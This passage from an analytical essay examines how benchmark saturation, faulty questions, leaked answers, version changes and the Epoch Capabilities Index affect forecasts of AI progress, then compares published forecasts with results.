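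If the 41 problems are a random sample from a large pool, solving 40 of them is compatible with a true success rate from 87% to 99.9%. That range is about 5.5 logits wide, or four years of progress in the hand-worked example. Fitting the curve to the raw percentages avoids infinite values, but then the latest models hardly affect the estimated pace, because curves that pass through 98% and 99.5% are only 1.5 points apart.

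Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Their sample was 60 text-only benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each, they took the score of the best model, *s*₁, and of the fifth best, *s*₅, and calculated

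$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

where *n* is the number of questions. *R* compares the gap between the two models with the gap that chance could produce. The index *S* is 1 when the models are tied and falls towards 0 as they move apart. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and on 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

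The number of benchmarks rated as saturated depends heavily on the √*n* in the formula, where *n* is the number of questions. The standard statistical calculation would use *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to keep a few enormous tests from dominating, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on that test and the fifth best scores 75%, the index is 0.85, which is high saturation. With the full 500 questions, it would be 0.03, which is low. When the researchers tried the full count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much weaker than the ranking.

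The index also cannot distinguish a test that models have mostly solved from one they have mostly failed. If the best model solves 2 of 68 problems and the others none, *S* is 0.78, although 66 problems remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues recognize this case and call it stagnation, but their count of 29 is based on the index alone.

They also looked for features that make benchmarks last longer. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant when the researchers considered age alone, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors when they analyzed all the features together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower *S* as *n* grows for any given gap between models.

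Keeping the test questions private, which guards against leaked answers, made no detectable difference to whether benchmarks filled up. But only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the two groups' saturation rates would have to differ by nearly 40 percentage points to stand out from chance. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did not last noticeably longer than multiple-choice ones either. Tests created by experts seemed to last longer, but that comparison is uncertain because benchmarks of different origins also differed in age.

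### Faulty questions and false ceilings

A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between models at scores well below 100%, because correct answers to faulty questions earn no points. A forecaster who doesn't know that these questions limit the highest possible score will misread the trend.

Suppose 10% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, so the true ceiling is 90%, and the best models' log-odds of solving a sound question rise by a steady 1.39 a year. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% sees the following:

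| Year | Sound questions solved | Published score | True yearly gain in logits | Gain if the ceiling were 100% | Forecast made in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 1.39 | 1.15 | – |
| 2 | 94% | 85% | 1.39 | 0.77 | 89% |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 1.39 | 0.34 | 96% |

The forecast from the first two scores is 4 points too high after one more year and 8 points too high after two. It also predicts that the published score will pass 90% early in year 2, which will never happen. A forecaster who waits for all four scores will instead underestimate the pace of progress, because the yearly gains seem to shrink from 1.15 logits to 0.34 when the true pace hasn't changed.

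Faulty problems gave FrontierMath a false ceiling far below 90%. In an early check described in Epoch AI's *The Benchmark*, a second group of reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. According to 量子位, OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to review them. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final repairs corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

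Errors in benchmark problems are hard to notice while models fail nearly everything, because failing a faulty problem looks the same as failing a difficult one. The wording of one public problem described a different question from the one intended, and several models had been correctly solving the problem as written.

In its index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI now puts the error rate of version 1 at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. It rescales the old scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For Tier 4, it divides them by 0.6, which raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to 63%. The uncorrected best score rises by 50 points between March and June 2026, when version 2 replaced version 1, but the correction reduces that rise to about 25 points. The repairs therefore account for roughly half of the apparent improvement.

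The correction would have greatly improved a forecast. Drawing a line in log-odds through the scores from July 2025 and March 2026 and extending it by six months gives the following predictions for September:

| Assumed share of faulty problems | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 5%, the early estimate | 81% |
| 40%, the later estimate | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra's actual score | 97.6% |

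A line through two points is a crude forecast, and the September score came from OpenAI rather than Epoch AI. Still, the early estimate of the error rate, the only one available in March, would hardly have helped.

Dividing by 0.6 assumes that models never got credit for a faulty problem. Some errors may have been harmless, and a model can sometimes find the intended answer despite a mistake in the wording. If only a third of Tier 4 had been unsolvable, GPT-5.4 Pro's corrected score would be 57% instead of 63%. Running a few models on both versions would measure the effect of the errors better than counting them.

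In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit the quality of AI benchmarks, according to Stewart in *The Epoch Brief*. It may soon help forecasters who can't audit benchmarks themselves.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

The software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified had both faulty questions and leaked answers. OpenAI noted in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the models or the benchmark was to blame. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions.

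Some tests require details that a correct solution need not have. In one task, the test imports a helper function called get_annotation, so a solution without a function of that exact name fails before the test checks anything else. Other tests cover more than the task describes. OpenAI gives an example from the mathematics library SymPy, where the original programmers had fixed three problems in one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fail even after fixing the described problem correctly.

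The audit found such tests in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks have them. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models failed. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then be from 90% to 97% of the achievable score, or 1.25 logits instead of 0.35. This ceiling could therefore explain all of the apparent slowdown.

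But a model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original solution, including the name of the helper function. The tasks come from public software projects that AI developers also use as training data, and OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original human-written fixes or other specific details for some tasks. This contamination makes the ceiling uncertain, because a score well above 83.6% could come from skill at guessing what the tests require or from training on the answers.

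OpenAI therefore stopped reporting the benchmark. The coding table in its GPT-6 Astra announcement omits both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as the replacement seven months earlier. CAISI, however, ran SWE-bench Verified on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and Epoch AI still includes it in its index. A forecaster can continue the series with independent results, but needs to correct for the change of source when comparing them with OpenAI's old scores.

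### What leaked answers do to a trend

If a model remembers the answers to a share *c* of the questions, and the leaked questions are of average difficulty, its score rises from *p* to

$$p + c\,(1-p)$$

because memory helps only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The effect on a trend depends on whether *c* changes:

| Share of answers remembered | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Points per year |
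|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Always 10% | 46 | 55 | 64 | 9 |
| 0%, then 10%, then 20% | 40 | 55 | 68 | 14 |

When contamination stays constant across model generations, progress looks slightly slower than it is, because weak models gain the most from it. Progress looks faster than it is when contamination grows, which is more likely early in a benchmark's life because models trained before the questions existed can't have seen them, and each later generation has more chances to.

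Asking a model to reproduce an answer, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, can prove that it has seen the material, but does not show how much memorization raised its score. A model may also benefit from material it has seen but cannot recite.

Comparing a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not have seen gives an estimate, in percentage points, of the advantage from leaked answers. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. In Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions were held back. Neither difference was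 statistically significant. But only 53 solutions in Tiers 1 to 3 were held back, so the 10-point gap there has a standard error of almost 8 points, and the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage from leaked solutions.

Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, it worried that the model might have read about the software flaws in the test, so it built a second set from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

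Leaked knowledge could produce gaps of that size, but so could harder flaws or stricter scoring. Testing an older model, trained before either set of flaws was published, would help to separate these explanations. Any difference between its two scores would reflect only difficulty and scoring, so testers could subtract it from the gap for newer models. But such a model might be too weak to score on either set.

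### Joining an old version to a new one

After developers repair or replace a benchmark, forecasters need a way to put old and new scores on one scale. Costa's test estimates a slope from models tested on both versions. Any slope other than 1 means the new version changes the gaps between those models' scores.

For METR's time horizon, Costa found seven models with estimates from both version 1.0 and version 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new estimates against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A trend that doubles every 7 months on the old scale would therefore double every 5.8 months on the new one, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275.

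METR's doubling times since 2023, measured with its old and new tasks, imply a similar slope of 1.26. A forecaster who plotted the old and new estimates together without adjusting for this change of scale would mistake part of it for an acceleration.

The slope can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro:

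| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.976 |
| Probit, a similar S-shaped conversion based on the normal distribution | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

A lead of 10 percentage points on MMLU becomes a lead of about 13 on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds the gap stays almost the same, because that scale already spreads out scores near the ceiling. Log-odds are the more natural choice for a score that can't exceed 100%, but Costa points out that this does not make them correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer choices and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

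Six models are too few to show that the slope is 1. The interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the new test could make a trend up to about a fifth flatter or a sixth steeper. Costa calculates that both comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 shared models for MMLU and 31 for the time horizon, if the new models were as noisy and as widely spread as the old ones.

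Costa's method treats the old scores as exact, but they contain errors. Random errors in the variable on the horizontal axis normally make a fitted slope too small, so the true slope for the time horizon could be even higher than 1.206. Errors that both versions share, for example from tasks that appear in both, could offset this bias.

The uncertainty accumulates when a trend runs through several benchmarks. If each link between one benchmark and the next has an independent error of 10% in its slope, three links have a combined error of about 17%. A long chart of AI progress that passes through four tests may therefore look more precise than a short chart based on one, but be less useful for measuring how the pace has changed.

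### Anchors

Benchmark developers can make these links much more reliable by planning them before the old version disappears. Costa recommends testing a panel of anchor models on both versions under the same conditions, and choosing models that cover the whole range of old scores and several model families.

The error in the slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the anchor models' scores, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of models. Doubling the spread is therefore about as useful as testing four times as many models, so 8 models with twice the spread could roughly match the 31 that Costa's calculation requires. Testing several strong models with nearly equal scores would add little. The anchor models also have to remain available, which favors those with downloadable weights, because a company can stop offering the others at any time.

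Anchor questions are old questions kept in the new version of a benchmark, and scores on those alone provide a continuous series. FrontierMath already has such a set, since 31 of the 43 problems in version 2 of Tier 4 are the same as in version 1. Anyone with the results for each problem could compare GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-6 Astra on the unchanged private problems, without estimating how many of the others were solvable. The comparison would still need equal token budgets, and it would cover fewer problems than either full version.

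Anchor questions also become less useful over time. Once every model solves them, they no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and if their answers leak, new models look better than they are across the whole joined series. Benchmark developers therefore need to replace a few anchors at a time and keep the replacements secret.

Neither kind of anchor helps if the old test is full before models begin to score on the new one. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a successor made of 68 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Models with very different Tier 4 scores could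 all score zero here, so these results can't establish a slope between the two tests.

Because the new benchmark is public, later models may learn solutions as they appear. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, so models trained before then can't have learned one. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out every problem solved before their training data ended and compare all models on the rest. This prevents contamination, but it also removes the problems that AI solved first. If Epoch AI removes the two that GPT-6 Astra solved, Astra's score on the remaining 66 falls from 3% to zero. The next model's progress will then be measured from an artificially low starting point, as it is on a test whose organizers kept only the questions that models failed.

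## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Linking two benchmarks directly requires models that score in the useful range of both, and few models do when one test is old and the other new. An index links dozens of benchmarks, so a chain of other models and tests can connect two models that were never run on the same test. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes its method. Google DeepMind also funded the work.

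Forecasters can use the index the way Pimpale and colleagues used PC-1 in their backtest, but the models only need to have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, not identical ones.

### Ability, difficulty and steepness

The method gives each model *m* one ability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, α:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

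A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's steepness determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On ARC-AGI, which has a steepness of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a steepness of 0.08, it needs about 35. The steeper test separates models of similar ability better but is useful over a narrower range of abilities.

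Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, while a third model took both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Link | 90% | 20% | 2.20 |
| New | – | 60% | 3.99 |

If the easy test has difficulty 0 and steepness 1, the ability of each model that took it is the log-odds of its score, which is 0 for the old model and 2.20 for the link. If the hard test also has steepness 1, the link's score of 20% (log-odds of −1.39) puts that test's difficulty at 2.20 + 1.39 ≈ 3.58. The new model's score of 60% on the hard test (log-odds of 0.41) puts its ability at 3.58 + 0.41 = 3.99. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 3% for the old model on the hard test and about 98% for the new model on the easy one.

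The new model's estimated ability depends on the steepness of the hard test, which these scores do not determine. With a steepness of 2, its ability would be 3.09, and with a steepness of 0.5 it would be 5.78. All three versions fit the table perfectly. A second linking model makes it possible to estimate the steepness. If this second link scores 80% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one, it trails the first link by 0.81 in log-odds on both, so the two tests are equally steep. But if luck raised its score on the hard test from 10% to 13%, the estimated steepness would fall to 0.63 and the new model's ability would rise to 5.02, widening the new model's lead over the first link by more than half.

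Small samples are therefore a problem for statistical models of this kind. School examiners use the same mathematics, called item response theory, with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It estimates 253 numbers from these scores, or about one for every five scores. The paper also warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, and those scores give little information about where the curve starts to climb.

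### The trend and the 2028 forecast

The fit does not use release dates. When the researchers plotted the estimated abilities of record-setting models against their release dates, the points fell roughly on a straight line rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The yearly rise is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line by three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

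The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The paper sets the difficulty of an old reasoning test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so 0.55 units equal about 13 index points, and the forecast for 2028 converts to an index of about 192.

To make the forecast more concrete, the paper converts ability into METR's time horizon:

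$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C\,-\,4.58}\ \text{minutes}$$

It reports a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours. If so, 17 weeks equal about 71 working weeks of 40 hours, and a reader who assumes working weeks would underestimate the forecast by a factor of four. Entering an ability of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 11 calendar weeks, while 17 would need an ability of 4.5. Rounding matters this much because each additional 0.1 of ability multiplies the horizon by 1.45.

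### The acceleration of 2024

A straight line may not best describe the index's past growth. Epoch AI later fitted two joined lines to 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and the fit was best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI describes this in its headline as a 90% acceleration, though the two slopes give 85%.

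The evidence for a bend is good but not overwhelming. By one standard measure, the data favor two lines over one by a factor of 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 and the date of the bend from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a curve that steepens gradually, which would have no single date when the trend changed. It also relaxed its rules to include older models with only three scores, although it says leaving them out does not change the conclusions much.

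*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried such a test on simulated data with and without an acceleration, counting an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one. If one check in ten coincided with a real doubling, and the method detected every one, fewer than a quarter of its detections would be correct. On the historical data, the slope grew by a factor of 1.95, just short of the paper's threshold.

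The usual explanation for the speed-up is reasoning models, but the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after every resampled date for the bend. A newer analysis by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, suggests why. It fits one line to record-setting models with reasoning, which rises by 14 points a year, and another to those without, which rises by 6. When o1-mini appeared, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other. Two joined lines cannot represent a jump, so they have to bend before it happens. The two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, two months before the supposed bend.

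A jump and a bend have different causes but imply similar forecasts, because both analyses put recent growth at 14 to 15 points a year. The reasoning line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November. That is almost 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, but just inside the interval for that date. The comparison is approximate because each new fit changes the scores slightly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 in the data from 1 September and 162 when Lee compared it with GPT-6 Astra.

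### The Bayesian revision

The original method, least squares, gave a single best value for each ability, difficulty and slope. The paper's error bars showed how far one model's ability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they did not represent probabilities. In 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for every quantity, with their probabilities. Epoch AI names this built-in treatment of uncertainty as the method's advantage, and now reports an average and a 90% interval for each model.

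The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic test has less influence. If σ*_b* is the typical error on benchmark *b* at an expected score of 50%, the typical error at an expected score μ is

$$2\,\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

A benchmark with a standard error of 10 points in the middle of its range has a standard error of 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. A two-point miss, which least squares weighted equally at every score, now counts for much more near the ceiling, so nearly saturated tests can still inform the index. But the index also becomes more sensitive to faulty questions. If undiscovered mistakes in the questions cap scores at 97%, a model that should score 99% will appear to fall short by a full standard error.

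The two reference models have no interval, because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other interval describes a position relative to them, and models far below both are the least certain. Epoch AI's data from December 2025 and September 2026, both from before the revision reached its trend charts, show how much more the bottom of the scale can move than the top:

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 |
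|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 137.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

Some of the difference comes from the older models that Epoch AI added in December. A frontier trend that starts with GPT-4 hardly changes between the two versions, but a study of small or early models could get quite different growth rates from them.

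### Where the scores come from

The index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The scores come from three kinds of source:

| Source | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K |

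The count of 59 overstates the variety of benchmarks in the index. FrontierMath accounts for four entries because the index lists two groups of its tiers, each in two versions. If a model was tested on both versions, the index uses only its score on the newer one. The method treats each benchmark as one unit, whatever its size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting a test into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight without adding information.

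For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI keeps the highest score across settings, which slightly favors lucky results. It drops models with fewer than four scores. The description of the Bayesian method gives a stricter rule that requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models that can't be placed on the index from their scores, but it can also delay the inclusion of a very strong new model that has so far taken mostly easy tests.

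Of the 14 benchmarks in the developer-reported group, only the hacking test Cybench appeared after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Epoch AI added the group to cover a wider range of difficulty. Without it, the index could hardly extend back to 2023, because early models score close to zero on most current tests. The early part of the trend therefore depends heavily on scores that developers chose to publish.

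This matters less than one might expect if the bias is constant. Suppose developers' scores on a test are all too high by β in log-odds. Then

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)+\beta\big) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-(D-\beta/\alpha))\big)$$

The fit underestimates the test's difficulty but still estimates the models' abilities correctly. A change of source adds a false slope to an ordinary trend line but not to the index, because the index estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark.

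A bias that affects some models more than others does distort the trend. If the developers of the earliest models reported 73% on a test with a steepness of 0.1 when a fair score was 70%, those models' index scores would be about 1.5 points too high. If that inflation faded over two years as later developers reported fair scores, the measured early slope would be about 0.75 points a year too low. The true slope before April 2024 would then be 9.1 instead of 8.3, and the speed-up would be 1.7 instead of 1.85. Leaked answers would have the opposite effect if models from 2024 had seen more of MMLU in training than models from 2023. The measured early trend would then be too steep, and the true acceleration would be even larger than it looks.

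Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. The paper compared benchmarks that leading developers report with those they don't and found little difference, but the comparison covered the whole period, not the early years specifically. The early scores are also imprecise. In the September data, the 90% interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, almost three times as wide as GPT-5.2's.

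### Which errors pooling removes

The main argument for an index is that errors in individual benchmarks cancel out. Suppose a model's score on each of *n* benchmarks has an error with standard deviation *s*, and any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,s^2}{n} + \rho\, s^2$$

The first part shrinks as benchmarks are added. The second part does not depend on *n* at all. With an error of 5 points on each benchmark, the average has the following standard error:

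| Benchmarks | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 (the minimum for the index) | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 7 (about the average in the paper) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 59 (all of them) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

If benchmarks have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, even an unlimited number of them would provide no more information than ten independent ones. The same limit applies to the index, even though it weights its benchmarks instead of taking a plain average.

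Pooling works well against accidents that affect one test, such as a badly chosen scaffold or a lucky set of questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some evidence for this. Its pooled ability estimates explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Of the 38 individual benchmarks, 18 shared enough models with METR for a comparison, and the typical one explained 62%. Six of the 18 did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 97%, but each shared at most 13 models with METR. The researchers checked the relationship on randomly held-out models, so the result shows that the index describes models well but not that it predicts later ones.

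Other errors affect many tests together. A developer may train its model on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, or testers may allow newer models more computing time on everything. If such an effect raises a model's ability by *e* on every test, the expected score becomes

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m + e - D_b)\big)$$

and no amount of data from these tests can separate *e* from *C*. The Bayesian intervals do not include this uncertainty either, because the method assumes that a model's errors on different benchmarks are unrelated.

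If *e* is the same for all models, it cancels out when the two reference models set the scale. If *e* grows by one point a year, the index rises by 14 points in a year when ability rises by 13. Adding more benchmarks makes this wrong slope look more certain but doesn't correct it.

Epoch AI says it counters the risk that developers publish only flattering results by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which appear regardless of the outcome. This works well against selective reporting but, as Epoch AI concedes, not against tuning, because a model tuned to a test also does well when someone else runs it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell behind on tests its developer had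 not reported, are consistent with this.

Benchmarks in the same field can also share errors. The index describes each model with a single number, although two factors describe the scores better. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. Adding more coding tests could reverse the order, because Astra is weaker at software engineering. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member mentions plans to let users choose their own benchmarks, which would let a forecaster see how much the trend depends on the selection.

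### What one index point means

A more basic objection is that the index has no natural unit. A model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80, because the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI agrees and calls individual values meaningless on their own, but it says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

That claim depends on the choice of formula, and the benchmark scores cannot confirm it. Define a second scale on which ability doubles with every 5 index points, starting from 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

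| Model | Index | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 174 | 446 |

If the formula uses the logarithm of the second scale, it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark as it does with the index, so the data fit both scales equally well. Progress since 2024 has been roughly steady on the index but has sped up sharply on the second scale, where the step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 was almost 30 times as large as the step before it. The second scale is also plausible, because 5 index points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

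The objection also applies to claims about acceleration. Epoch AI argues that absolute slopes mean nothing but that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. That is true only if index points below 128, roughly the record in April 2024, represent as much progress as points above it. Stretching the lower part of the scale by a factor of 1.85 would remove the acceleration. The curves for individual benchmarks would then need a kink at 128, which is a less natural assumption than a plain logistic curve. The plain curve also fits reasonably well, and in the paper it explains 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But a good fit supports the S-shape of the curves more than the exact spacing of abilities, because other S-shaped curves with slightly different tails could fit about as well.

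The tests may have contributed to the bend. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards reward long reasoning in mathematics and code, which is what reasoning models are best at. If new models are stronger in the fields the new tests cover than in general, the index rises faster even if overall progress does not. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, by 40% in October. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and so would favor the same models, and because the time horizon is now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

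A forecaster can still use the index, as long as the final prediction is about something observable. Epoch AI describes the work as an early attempt and wants scores measured under comparable conditions. Until those exist, forecasters can at least use the formula to convert an index forecast back into benchmark scores. The trend value of 169.9 for the end of 2026 implies about 88% on WeirdML, with a prediction interval from 84% to 92%. If WeirdML has an error of 10 points in the middle of its range, a single model's score would typically differ from the forecast by another 6 or 7 points.

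## How published forecasts have turned out

In March 2025, Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves to predict benchmark scores for January 2026. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, relied on human judgment instead. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

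| Benchmark | Curve, low elicitation | Curve, high elicitation | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

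The high-elicitation curve and the survey both overestimated SWE-bench Verified, by 6 and 7 points respectively, and underestimated Cybench, by 16 and 20. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, the survey was almost exactly right, but the curve was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 in December 2026, about a year later than it happened.

Nearly two in five respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is much weaker evidence of good calibration than hundreds of independent forecasts would be, because all the respondents were forecasting the same five results. The respondents were also an unusual group. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter,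 and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

### Who measured the results

Anthropic reported the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for its own Claude Opus 4.5. That score is a fair test of the high-elicitation forecast, which also relied on the best public results, but not of the low-elicitation forecast, for which Pimpale and colleagues ran every model in one simple scaffold with at most 50 messages and two million tokens. The closest check on the low-elicitation forecast is CAISI's measurement of 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, only weeks after the forecast date. CAISI used its own simple scaffold and set its own token budget, so the comparison is rough, but the low-elicitation forecast of 54% was probably much too low.

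Epoch AI does not say who ran the test that produced the 82% score on Cybench, or which scaffold they used. Its figure of 1.13 for RE-Bench comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, although the survey's question covered all seven. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

The number of attempts also differed on RE-Bench. The survey's organizers accepted the best of many attempts as long as the total cost stayed below that of human experts. Their starting figure of 0.61 came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 attempts at each task and keeping the best. The highest score in Pimpale and colleagues' data was 0.51. If their forecast had started from 0.61 with the same growth in log-odds, it would have been about 0.84 instead of 0.73, and the error would have been roughly a quarter smaller.

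The OSWorld forecast is the hardest to score. The benchmark's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since updated a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. The survey median was below both figures, and its error is twice as large when measured against the second.

### Starting scores that misled forecasters

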